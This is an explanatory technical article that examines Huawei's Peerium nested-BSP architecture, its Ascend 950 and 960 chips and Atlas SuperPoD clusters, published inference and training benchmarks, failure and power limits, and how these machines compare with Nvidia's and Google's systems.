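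AI developers also came up with nested programs on their own, as Liao acknowledges. Communication libraries have long offered hierarchical collectives, in which the chips in each server combine their results before sending anything to other servers. With eight chips per server, this can cut traffic between servers to an eighth of the amount if every chip sent its full results.

The attempt to build a very large commercial machine around the model, with one protocol across its levels, seems newer. In 2016, Bisseling and Yzelman described portable software for Multi-BSP as unfinished work, because it has to adapt to any number of levels. If Huawei can provide such software for thousands of chips, it will be a substantial engineering achievement. Liao's survey of scientific programs is also useful, since programmers can learn from it which parts of familiar codes to keep close together.

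Huawei claims much more in its publicity. The English press release says that Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm" and "extends" von Neumann's single-machine architecture. The Chinese announcement, which appears in 华侨网's *华为：突破冯·诺依曼单机架构* (2026), says that it breaks through both. By the end of September, Huawei had softened the English version to "extends the parallelism paradigm of Turing". The phrase is odd because the machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 carries out one step at a time.

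Turing's theory concerns what a machine can compute given unlimited time and memory. A million processors can work faster than one, but they can't compute anything that one couldn't, since a single processor with enough memory could do each one's work in turn. Perhaps Huawei meant that Peerium departs from step-by-step computing, but parallel computers did that decades ago.

Liao's paper makes much more modest claims than the press release and is more reliable on this point. It explains Turing's theory correctly and calls the nested machine "a continuation of von Neumann's idea, not a break from it". Even the line Liao draws from Turing through von Neumann to BSP follows Valiant, who compared BSP's relation to the theory of parallel computing with the relation of von Neumann's design to Turing's theorem.

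### What a million processors means

Figures of a million or more were already familiar in this field. Valiant wrote in 1990 that BSP was neutral about the number of processors, "be it two or one million". The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 had 3.12 million processor cores, though a core is only a small part of an AI chip. Liao mentioned systems of up to a million chips at Hot Chips in August 2025, more than a year before Huawei announced Peerium.

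For now, the claim describes what the design should allow. Live Science reported it as something Huawei's engineers say the architecture can "one day" do. 华侨网 reported a possible route, in which clusters of Atlas 960 machines grow from 512,000 chips to a million by using several parallel sets of network connections. The installation Huawei was deploying in September has about a quarter of that number. The closest thing to a test is Huawei's earlier simulation of UB-Mesh, which covered only up to about 64,000 chips.

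The press release promises "strong scaling" to a million processors, meaning that a job of fixed size keeps getting faster as the machine grows. This is harder than giving a bigger machine a bigger job. Nesting can help. Suppose a job takes 8,192 chips one second of calculation and needs the 1,000 synchronizations from the earlier example. A million chips, 122 times as many, could do the calculation in 8.2 milliseconds. With 10 milliseconds of flat synchronization, the whole job would run only 56 times faster than on 8,192 chips. With 1 millisecond of nested synchronization, it would run 109 times faster. These figures leave out the time spent moving data, so a real job would gain less.

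Training has another limit, because data parallelism can't grow indefinitely without harming the model. Past that point, a laboratory has to divide the work on each example more finely, which requires more communication. The promised strong scaling is therefore least certain for training, the job Huawei emphasizes most.

The barrier itself shouldn't be the main obstacle. If each chip signals nine others per round, six rounds are enough to reach a million chips. Even at 10 microseconds per round, the barrier would take only 60 microseconds, which is negligible if the chips synchronize once every few seconds.

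Failures are a bigger problem. At Meta's rate of interruptions per GPU, a million chips would be interrupted roughly every three minutes, while Huawei Cloud allows up to 10 minutes to recover from a failure. If every failure stopped the whole machine for that long, it would make almost no progress. The smaller groups would have to recover from most failures without stopping the rest of the machine. Liao says that each level should contain its own failures but doesn't explain how a group would catch up after a failure before the next outer barrier.

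Electricity also limits the size of a cluster. At about 100 kilowatts for each cabinet of 64 chips, a million Atlas 950 chips would need nearly 1.6 gigawatts for the compute cabinets alone. When a journalist asked whether 256,000 cards was the technology's upper limit, Liao answered partly in terms of power, calling roughly 200,000 a conservative number for a single data-centre campus in China. A million chips might therefore have to be spread across several campuses, and the extra distance would make only the least frequent exchanges between campuses practical.

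By Liao's test, an installation of a million chips could work as one computer only for programs that nest well. Liao tells programmers to keep other programs inside one SuperPoD, so for those programs the installation would be more than a hundred separate computers.

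## Which machines are built on it?

Huawei's AI hardware ranges from a single accelerator card to clusters of several hundred thousand chips. The newest machines use two chip models, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT. Both contain the same die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, but Huawei packages it with different memory for different jobs.

### Two chips from one die

The first two columns of figures below come from Eric Xu's 2025 keynote. The last column gives per-chip figures, calculated by dividing the 64-chip cabinet totals in Huawei's Atlas 950 specifications by 64. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

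| | 950PR, announced | 950DT, announced | 950DT, in the Atlas 950 specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS |
| HBM | No figure in the keynote | 144 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | No figure in the keynote | 4 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second |
| Links to other chips | 2 terabytes per second | 2 terabytes per second | No separate figure |

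Shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less precise. Huawei has its own 8-bit format, HiF8, which Xu said is almost as precise as 16-bit. The chips also handle 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, but the keynote gives no speeds for them.

The two kinds of memory suit different stages of answering a request. In the first stage, prefill, a chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. At the announced speeds, a 950DT can do 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, and each token needs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the chip does 16,384 operations with every parameter it reads, so slower memory would hardly matter. When it writes an answer for one user, it does only two operations per parameter, and more than 99 per cent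 of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Serving about 125 users at once would use all of that capacity if reading their key-value caches took no time.

Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for prefill, the first stage of inference, and gives it cheaper memory. It also recommends the chip for running systems that suggest products or videos, which look up many small, scattered pieces of data. The 950 chips can fetch 128 bytes at a time. The previous generation had to fetch 512, so it wasted three-quarters of its memory bandwidth when a program needed only 128. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the second stage of inference, which both need fast memory and links.

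The cut in memory from 144 to 96 gigabytes matters much more than the slightly lower speeds. The reason may be HBM supply, which the research organisation Epoch AI considers the main near-term limit on Huawei's production, though Huawei could also sell a version with more memory. If software can use 80 per cent of the memory, Kimi K3 at two bytes per parameter needs at least 73 chips instead of 49, so it no longer fits in one cabinet. Training a model with 40 trillion parameters would take more than 8,300 chips before counting activations, so it no longer fits in a full Atlas 950.

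### Cards, appliances and air-cooled servers

The smallest product is the Atlas 350, a card with one 950PR. A company can use one card alone or connect up to four through UnifiedBus so that they share memory and computing power. Huawei said at launch that the card ran recommendation services 2.5 times as well as earlier models.

The appliance that George presented in Sandton is for customers who don't want to assemble a system themselves. According to Gibson, George called it the fastest way to get from delivery to a working AI system. Gibson's article doesn't name the chip. The "more than 60 scenarios" in the sales pitch resemble the 60-odd business uses that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July, which Li Na (2026) mentioned in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai. If they are the same, much of the software comes from Chinese projects, and South African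 buyers should ask how much of it works in their languages and with their regulations.

The air-cooled servers come next in size. Huawei said in 2025 that customers could join 128 of its eight-chip Atlas 850 servers into a group of 1,024 NPUs. The newer Atlas 850E has a lower limit, at least for now. Li Na reported that one air-cooled SuperPoD can grow to 96 cards, or 12 servers if each still holds eight. The 850E uses phase-change cooling, in which a fluid carries heat away by evaporating and condensing, so the building needs no liquid-cooling pipes. Ninety-six chips are plenty for running most open models and post-training the smaller ones, but too few for training a frontier model from scratch.

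### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Besides its 64 950DTs, an Atlas 950 compute cabinet holds 16 of Huawei's own general-purpose processors and has room for about 12 terabytes of ordinary memory. The full design's 128 compute cabinets do add up to 8,192 NPUs, and the other totals in the 2025 announcement also agree with the figures for one chip:

| | 8,192 chips as announced | Huawei's stated total | 8,192 chips at the later specifications |
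|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 8.2 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS | 7.5 EFLOPS |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 16.4 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | 14.6 EFLOPS |
| HBM | 1,180 terabytes | 1,152 terabytes | 786 terabytes |
| Links between chips | 16.4 petabytes per second | 16.3 petabytes per second | No separate figure |

An EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, and a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. The memory figures differ slightly because Huawei counted 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte. These totals are peak figures, the sum of what every chip could do if it never had to wait.

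Liao's Peerium paper gives an "aggregate memory bandwidth" of 6.7 petabytes per second, or about 0.82 terabytes per second for each of the 8,192 chips. But a 950DT reads its own HBM at 4 terabytes per second, which would make 32.8 petabytes per second for the whole machine, almost five times Liao's figure. The 0.82 terabytes is very close to the 800 gigabytes per second that Eric Xu gave for links between cabinets, so Liao's figure is most likely the combined rate at which the chips can reach memory in other cabinets.

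On that reading, the phrase "memory bandwidth" is defensible, since UnifiedBus lets a chip address distant memory, but it could easily mislead a buyer. A 950DT takes 24 milliseconds to read 96 gigabytes from its own HBM and about 120 milliseconds to read the same amount from memory in another cabinet, so programs still have to keep the data they use most on the chip that uses it.

No one seems to have shown an Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips in public. The machine that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, and Li Na gave its speed as 1 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. At the later specifications, 16 cabinets would reach 0.94 EFLOPS, so Huawei had rounded up. In October, ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) described a machine for a conference in Jinan that also had 16 cabinets and 1,024 chips, despite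 the number in the headline.

In March, Huawei was still advertising up to 8,192 NPUs in Barcelona, in a release carried by AAP as *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing at MWC Barcelona*. But by September, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua was reporting in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) that the maximum per SuperPoD had risen from 1,024 cards in the 950 generation to 4,096 in the next. Perhaps Huawei has postponed the full-size machine, or customers prefer to buy several smaller ones. Until a full-size machine appears, it is safer to treat 8,192 as the design limit and 1,024 as the actual product size. A machine of 1,024 chips with 96 gigabytes each could hold a model of just under 5 trillion parameters for training, again not counting memory for activations. Liao told journalists in September that models had already reached about 5 trillion parameters, according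 to 中国经济网.

Huawei says the 1,024-chip machine has 256 terabytes of unified memory addresses. This is exactly the range of a 48-bit address, counting 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte, so it probably describes how much memory the chips can address, not how much is installed. With all its memory slots full, the machine would have about 288 terabytes, slightly more than that limit. A full Atlas 950, eight times the size, would have 768 terabytes of HBM alone. If the limit does come from 48-bit addresses, the full machine would need longer addresses or would have to split its memory into several address spaces, which would make it less like a single computer.

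The exhibited machine also had a stated round-trip latency of 3 microseconds. Huawei's earlier figure of 2.1 microseconds may be for one direction, in which case the machine's latency is lower than planned. If the earlier figure was for the round trip, the latency is about 40 per cent higher than planned.

### SuperPoDs without AI chips

The TaiShan 950 applies the same architecture to general-purpose processors, for databases, virtual machines and other ordinary business software. The version Xu announced in 2025 had up to 16 servers with 32 processors and 48 terabytes of memory. Xu offered it to banks as a replacement for mainframes.

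Huawei enlarged it greatly in September 2026. It can now have up to 4,096 servers and a shared memory pool of up to 256 terabytes, according to the company's release in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). That is only 64 gigabytes per server, compared with 3 terabytes in the earlier version. Most of each server's memory would therefore be outside the pool, unless the new servers have far less memory than the old ones. Huawei now promotes the machine for AI agents, which need general-purpose processors to run the programs they write and to search stored documents.

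### The 256,000-card cluster

In 2025, Xu promised an Atlas 950 SuperCluster, made up of 64 full SuperPoDs, for the fourth quarter of 2026. It would have 524,288 chips in 10,240 cabinets and a peak speed of 524 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. Customers could connect the SuperPoDs with ordinary Ethernet switches, using either UnifiedBus over Ethernet, which Huawei recommends, or the existing standard for RDMA over Ethernet.

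The 256,000-card cluster Huawei is actually building has about half as many chips. Huawei's summary of the September question session described the cluster as "being deployed and tested", which doesn't mean that all the cards were installed or had ever worked together on one job. The Peerium release doesn't name a customer or site.

Liao calls the cluster a "256K-node class" system. In the binary sense, 256K is 262,144, which is 32 SuperPoDs of 8,192 or 256 of 1,024, so the size of the SuperPoDs can't be inferred from the size of the cluster. At 64 chips and about 100 kilowatts per cabinet, 256,000 cards fill 4,000 compute cabinets and need about 400 megawatts. Their peak speed would be about 235 EFLOPS at the later specifications.

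ChinaTechNews reported an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for a group of 1,000 chips. If that holds in daily use, it is several times better than what Meta recorded with Llama 3.1. But 256 such groups together would still have a failure about every 70 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole job for the 10 minutes that Huawei Cloud allows for recovery, the cluster would lose about an eighth of its time, plus any time spent repeating work.

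A second large installation is planned. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a September Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It is unclear whether these chips are part of the 256,000.

### The Atlas 960

In September 2026, David Wang, who shares the rotating chairmanship with Xu, presented the next SuperPoD, the Atlas 960E. It holds up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips and has a peak speed of 8 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 16 EFLOPS in 4-bit. Each chip therefore does 2 PFLOPS in 8-bit and 4 PFLOPS in 4-bit, twice the announced speed of a 950. The new machine would need half as many chips to match the peak speed of the full Atlas 950 in the 2025 plan.

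It is also much smaller than the Atlas 960 Huawei originally planned. Xu's 2025 version had 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets, 176 of them for computing. The new one has about a quarter as many chips, though the "E" may mean that a larger model will follow. Xu told journalists that the chip's specifications hadn't changed since 2025 and only the schedule was faster. The 2025 totals work out at 288 gigabytes of HBM per chip, while TechNode reports up to 1 petabyte for the new SuperPoD, or about 244 gigabytes per chip. The difference may just be rounding, but after the cut to the 950DT it is worth checking when the specifications appear.

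Huawei had planned the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. Cooter's *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026) reports that it now expects the 960DT nine months earlier, in the first quarter, and the 960PR in the third. The largest machine, the liquid-cooled 960E, may not arrive any sooner, however. Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 for an air-cooled Atlas 960 and the fourth for a liquid-cooled one. That is the large SuperPoD's original date, and the machine is now smaller than first planned. In September, Huawei said it was testing its Atlas 960 system with near-packaged optics.

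Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reported that the Ascend 970 will follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with double the computing speed of the one before. The 2025 roadmap had already put the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028.

### What Huawei has delivered

| Product | Plan in September 2025 | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, up to 384 Ascend 910Cs | Already on sale | More than 1,000 in place by September 2026 |
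| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | On sale, in modest volumes as of September 2026 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 chips, fourth quarter of 2026 | First systems of up to 1,024 chips in operation, volume supply due around the turn of the year |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 chips, fourth quarter of 2026 | 256,000 cards in deployment and testing |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 chips, fourth quarter of 2027 | 4,096 chips, under test, due in the second half of 2027 |

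Only the Atlas 900 A3 has a long record of deliveries. Huawei counted more than 300 in September 2025, more than 750 in July 2026 and more than 1,000 in September 2026. A thousand of them would contain up to 384,000 chips. The count rose by an average of 45 machines a month until July 2026 and then by about 125 a month, a surprisingly large increase. Deliveries may have sped up, but Huawei may also have counted differently, since the July figure was for machines in commercial use and Xu's September 2026 figure was for machines delivered.

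The thousand machines were SuperPoDs with the older 910C, according to Caijing's account of Wang's speech and Xu's remarks the same day. Wallstreetcn mistakenly attributed the number to the new Atlas 950.

Wang and Xu seem to disagree about the 950. Wang said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were already in large-scale commercial use, while Xu said that those with the 950DT were still in testing. Wang may have been including systems with the 950PR, which had been on sale for longer, though Xu said that even this chip's volumes were not very large. Xu's answer is the better guide for anyone waiting for an Atlas 950, because it specifies the chip and a supply date.

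Reports since then fit Xu's version. Some 950DT systems are running, but there is no sign yet of mass deliveries. ServerNews reported that Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started a liquid-cooled cluster for up to 1,024 950DTs in September. A second cluster, which cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), opened in the port city of Shantou in mid-November to process requests from customers abroad. At the end of that month, *华为昇腾超节点规模商用* (2026), a short digest of brokers' research on the Chinese financial site CFi, mentioned a pool of more than 10,000 Ascend 950 cards at China Telecom but gave no details. For outsiders, Huawei's cloud service is probably the easiest way to try the new chips.

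## How well do these machines run large models?

The most complete public data is on an older machine, CloudMatrix384, the cloud version of the Atlas 900 A3. Huawei Cloud uses it to run open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Huawei staff wrote both of the main papers on it, so their measurements are not independent. Much less public data is available on training, and results for the 950 generation are scattered and come mostly from Huawei's customers.

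### Inside CloudMatrix384

A CloudMatrix384 has 48 servers with eight Ascend 910C chips each. Each chip has two dies that the software treats as separate processors, for a total of 768. The machine also has 192 general-purpose processors, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). UnifiedBus connects all these chips and processors. Another network connects the machine to outside services, and a scale-out network can connect it to other SuperPoDs.

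Any die can read or write another die's memory over UnifiedBus. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team, 2025) describes two ways of doing so. Small copying engines next to the cores start quickly but move at most a few hundred kilobytes at a time, while larger engines can move gigabytes but take longer to start. The small engines also fetch data from the chip's own memory, so a core can access another die's memory in much the same way as local memory. Sending less than a megabyte between servers took under 20 microseconds, including confirmation of arrival.

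Huawei gives different chips different parts of the work of answering a request:

1. A scheduler sends the prompt to a prefill group, taking into account how busy each group is, how long the prompt is, and whether a group has already processed part of it.
2. The prefill group processes the prompt and stores the key-value cache.
3. The scheduler picks a decode group, which copies the cache over once it has enough free memory.
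4. The decode group writes the answer. At each mixture-of-experts layer, its dies send tokens to the experts (dispatch) and collect the results (combine).

Prefill depends so little on fast links that Huawei runs some of it on older 910B servers outside the SuperPoD, while decode runs only on CloudMatrix384. In the production set-up that the xDeepServe paper describes, half of the 16 servers handle prefill, so a good part of the work of serving a model doesn't require a SuperPoD.

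Huawei has also tried splitting decode itself, with 480 dies for attention (the part of the model that reads the key-value cache) and 288 for the experts. Attention takes longer as the text grows, while the experts' work depends mainly on the number of tokens, so an operator can adjust the two groups separately. In each layer, data took 0.17 milliseconds to reach the experts and 0.19 to return, while the experts' calculation took 0.12. Huawei keeps the expert dies busy during these transfers by dividing the attention dies into three sets that take turns using them.

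### What 2,400 tokens per second means

The results below are for DeepSeek models of 671 billion parameters. The last row is a representative production workload.

| Test | Length of text | Time per output token | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, prefill | 4,000-token prompts | Does not apply | 6,688 tokens per second |
| Zuo and colleagues, decode | 4,000 tokens in the cache | Under 50 milliseconds | 1,943 tokens per second |
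| Zuo and colleagues, faster decode | 4,000 tokens in the cache | Under 15 milliseconds | 538 tokens per second |
| xDeepServe, 144 chips | 2,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | About 50 milliseconds | 2,400 tokens per second |
| xDeepServe, 384 chips, attention and experts apart | 2,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | About 50 milliseconds | 2,400 tokens per second |
| xDeepServe, production, 128 chips | On average 13,000 in, 2,100 out | 34.8 milliseconds | Not stated |

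The 2,400 figure is the speed of a chip serving many people at once. In the 144-chip test, each die worked on 60 requests, or 120 per chip. Each round of decoding took 93 milliseconds, with a 2-millisecond gap before the next. In each round the model predicted one extra token, which was correct about 90 per cent of the time, so a round produced an average of about 1.9 tokens per request. Dividing 95 milliseconds by 1.9 gives 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second for each of the 120 requests.

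The allowed delay per token strongly affects a chip's total output. By the same arithmetic, at 50 milliseconds per token the decode test by Zuo and colleagues handled up to 97 requests per chip at once, and at 15 milliseconds about eight. At the shorter delay, each user got answers more than three times as fast, but the chip's total output fell by 72 per cent. With fewer requests, a chip produces fewer tokens each time it reads the model's parameters.

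Longer texts also slow decoding. Attention took 21.8 per cent of a round when requests were about 3,000 tokens long. Requests in the production workload are typically 14,000 tokens long. If attention time grows in proportion to length, the same batch size would need about 89 milliseconds per token at that length, and Huawei would have to reduce the batch to stay under 50 milliseconds.

The result also depends on precision and on how often the guesses succeed. Huawei converted the model to 8-bit whole numbers, which need half as much data per parameter as 16-bit numbers. Zuo and colleagues found that the converted model still performed comparably to DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. If only half of the guessed tokens had been right, the speed would have dropped to about 1,900 tokens per second.

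The figure also excludes prefill, because the 144-chip test processed every prompt before timing began. At the prefill speed that Zuo and colleagues measured, including the prompts would lower the output to roughly 1,770 tokens per second. The xDeepServe paper states in its conclusion that Huawei runs DeepSeek models "in production" at 2,400 tokens per second, but its evaluation describes a test with fixed lengths, and the usual production target is a stricter 35 milliseconds per token. Actual output per chip is therefore probably well below 2,400 tokens per second.

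At these speeds, prefill reached about a third of the chip's peak computing speed. Decode, at 2,400 tokens per second, reached about 12 per cent, and a low share is normal for decode. These estimates assume a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per chip, which the efficiency figures in the paper by Zuo and colleagues imply. DeepSeek's model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, with two operations for each, or 74 billion operations in total.

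### Waiting and breaking down

Dispatch and combine took about 36 per cent of each decoding round in the 144-chip test, and their duration varied widely:

| Operation | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | 185 microseconds | 234 microseconds | 1,231 microseconds |
| Combine | 165 microseconds | 312 microseconds | 2,939 microseconds |

The xDeepServe team attributes the variation to waiting, because some dies finish attention later than others and some experts receive more tokens. Devraj and colleagues found something similar on small groups of Nvidia GPUs. If every exchange across the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers had been as quick as the shortest one, each round would have been about 11 milliseconds (an eighth) shorter.

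The team writes that "no system can truly scale if global synchronizations remain in the data path", and wants future software to pass data along without making the whole system wait. This goal is in tension with Peerium, whose programming model relies on barriers, although Nested BSP is meant to keep the widest ones rare.

One broken chip can stop a whole decode group. At first, Huawei restarted the entire cluster after a failure. Later it restarted prefill and decode separately, and sometimes shut down a prefill group to free chips for decode. A decode group can now continue with fewer chips, as long as at least one copy of every expert survives. After a brief network fault, all the dies go back one round and repeat it. If part of a chip's memory fails, the software stops using that part, and some requests may be lost. These methods are sensible, but Huawei gives no failure rates or recovery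 times, so their effect on the service is unknown.

### Training on Ascend

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the arithmetic the model strictly requires as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed. Waiting, communication and repeated calculations all lower it.

In June 2026, a team in Shenzhen that included Huawei staff post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. James (2026) put the number of chips at 1,000 in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which takes far more memory than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. The training reached an MFU of over 30 per cent, according to the city government's announcement, which IT之家 reported in *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026).

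The announced post-training run shows that about 1,000 Ascend chips can train a very large model with reasonable efficiency. But post-training is usually much shorter than training from scratch, so it is a weaker test of reliability. The announcement also omits how often the run stopped.

Huawei's own Pangu models are better evidence of long runs. In 2025, the company reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs at an MFU of 30 per cent. A dense Pangu model with 135 billion parameters reached over 50 per cent on 8,192 NPUs. One would expect the mixture-of-experts model to have a lower MFU, since such models exchange more data for each calculation.

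The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the trouble contributed to a delay in the model's release. The Shenzhen run suggests that Ascend has improved since then, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could now train a frontier model from scratch on Ascend chips.

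Huawei's Yang Chaobin said in September that UnifiedBus raises MFU in a cluster of 100,000 cards from 20 to 35 per cent, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026). The figures may come from a simulation. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026) cites simulated data from Huawei in which communication can take more than 40 per cent of training time at that size. With the higher MFU, the cluster would finish the same work in 43 per cent less time. UnifiedBus would therefore have to eliminate nearly all the communication delay, or the comparison must include other improvements.

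Faults would reduce the useful share further. At the hardware failure rate that ChinaTechNews reported, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on recovery from failures, calculates that failures at this rate reduce MFU by 19 per cent if the system saves its progress every 30 minutes. Huawei might do somewhat better. With the 10-minute recovery that Huawei Cloud aims for and an average of 15 minutes of lost work, each failure would waste 25 minutes out of 180, or 14 per cent. That would lower an MFU of 35 per cent to an average of about 30 per cent over the whole run.

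### Early results from the 950

DeepSeek has published the most informative results so far. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, along with data from its live service. According to the announcement, reprinted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), the chips already handle large amounts of user traffic. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data cover two hours.

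凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reported a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, with requests averaging 98,440 tokens. The wait was short mainly because 97.2 per cent of the input was already cached, as happens when a user or an AI agent resends a long conversation with a little added. The chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. Each card can process 26,030 new tokens per second at full load, so one card would need about 3.8 seconds for an average request with nothing cached.

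After that, each answer arrived at 137.9 tokens per second, nearly five times as fast as on CloudMatrix384 in production, which took 34.8 milliseconds per token (about 29 tokens per second). The new chip doesn't account for all of the difference, because Flash is a different and smaller model. The headline in 凤凰网 mistakenly gives 137.9 as the output of a whole card, which would be very low because a card serves many answers at once. The data come from paying users rather than a prepared test, so they are good evidence that the 950DT can run a commercial service well.

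MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second per 950DT (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Comparing this figure with the 910C's 2,400 doesn't show which chip is faster, because the models differ, and the length of the texts and the permitted delay may differ too.

Outside testing has begun, but only on a small scale. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) examined a step-by-step record from Huawei of 16 Ascend processors running DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The record shows that the software overlaps some calculations to save time, but the analysis gives no overall speed. Huawei publishes its V4 benchmarks as time per decoding round, so customers can apply their own success rate for guessed tokens. Shan and colleagues praise this approach, which avoids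 the uncertainty in the 2,400 figure.

In October, Shan and Patel tested the computing and memory speed of the 950PR (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). This was an outside benchmark of the chip, but not of a SuperPoD. A buying guide on the Chinese site Sina (选购思维课, *用昇腾950DT跑批量AI绘图，实际效率高不高啊？*, 2026) mentions a test of 64 linked 950DTs by a China Mobile team, also in October. Delays at the slow end were 1.66 times the median, so they were fairly consistent. But the test took place at a Huawei research centre, and the guide gives no source for its figures.

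No training results for the 950DT are public yet. Eric Xu described the tests to journalists in September as "pretty good", according to Huawei's summary, and predicted that many developers would train on 950DT SuperPoDs from 2027. Nobody outside Huawei seems to have published a benchmark of a complete Atlas 950 for training or serving models.

### Testing the one-computer claim

A convincing test would start by running the same training job on SuperPoDs of different sizes. The standard measure is

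scaling efficiency = increase in speed ÷ increase in number of chips

Suppose 1,024 chips process 1 million tokens per second and 8,192 chips process 7.2 million. Eight times the chips give 7.2 times the speed, so the efficiency is 90 per cent. To test the strong scaling that Huawei promises for Peerium, testers must keep the batch size fixed as they add chips, because enlarging the batch would make high efficiency much easier to reach.

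Training often scales well on ordinary clusters, so even excellent scaling wouldn't show that UnifiedBus was responsible. The testers would also need to run the job on the same 8,192 chips arranged as eight smaller SuperPoDs, connected only by a scale-out network. If that arrangement were nearly as fast, a customer would have little reason to pay for one large machine. The tests should include a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of experts, which Huawei left out of its UB-Mesh simulations.

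The testers should also time collectives while the machine is running a real job. They should report the slowest exchanges as well as the average, because one late chip delays the whole group. If each chip has a one-in-10,000 chance of being late for an exchange, a group of 288 will be delayed about 3 per cent of the time, and a group of 8,192 about 56 per cent. If the testers also separated the wait for late chips from the time data spend in transit, the results would show whether the network or the chips need improvement.

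Finally, the test has to count all the time lost to faults, including time spent repeating work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that on a cluster of 98,000 GPUs, each failure stopped training for 10 minutes, and only 44 per cent of the time went into useful training. With software that lets healthy groups of GPUs continue while a damaged group recovers, each stop fell to 3 minutes and the useful share rose to 80 per cent.

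A few hours of testing would miss most of these losses. At the failure rate ChinaTechNews reported, a SuperPoD of 1,024 chips would have a hardware failure about every 12 days, or only three or four during the 40-day run that Huawei Cloud says its platform can sustain. A full Atlas 950 would have about 26 in the same period, enough to show how well it recovers.

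## How does it compare with Nvidia's and Google's systems?

Huawei's individual chips are far behind those of both companies, so the comparison depends on how much its larger groups of chips make up for that. Nvidia's current machine is the Vera Rubin NVL72, one rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. Racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and three other cloud companies by mid-November 2026, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia said on 1 December it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. Google's counterpart is Ironwood, one of the AI chips it calls tensor processing units (TPUs). Google has since described two newer TPUs, the 8t and 8i.

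### The machines side by side

| | Atlas 950, as exhibited | Atlas 950, full design | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in one tightly joined group | 1,024 | 8,192 | 72 | 9,216 |
| 8-bit computing per chip | 0.92 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 4.6 PFLOPS |
| 8-bit computing per group | 0.94 EFLOPS | 7.5 EFLOPS | 1.26 EFLOPS | 42.5 EFLOPS |
| HBM per chip | 96 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 206 gigabytes |
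| HBM per group | 98 terabytes | 786 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes | 1,900 terabytes |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 2 terabytes per second | 2 terabytes per second | 3 terabytes per second | 1.2 terabytes per second |
| Link bandwidth per group | 2,050 terabytes per second | 16,400 terabytes per second | 216 terabytes per second | 11,100 terabytes per second |
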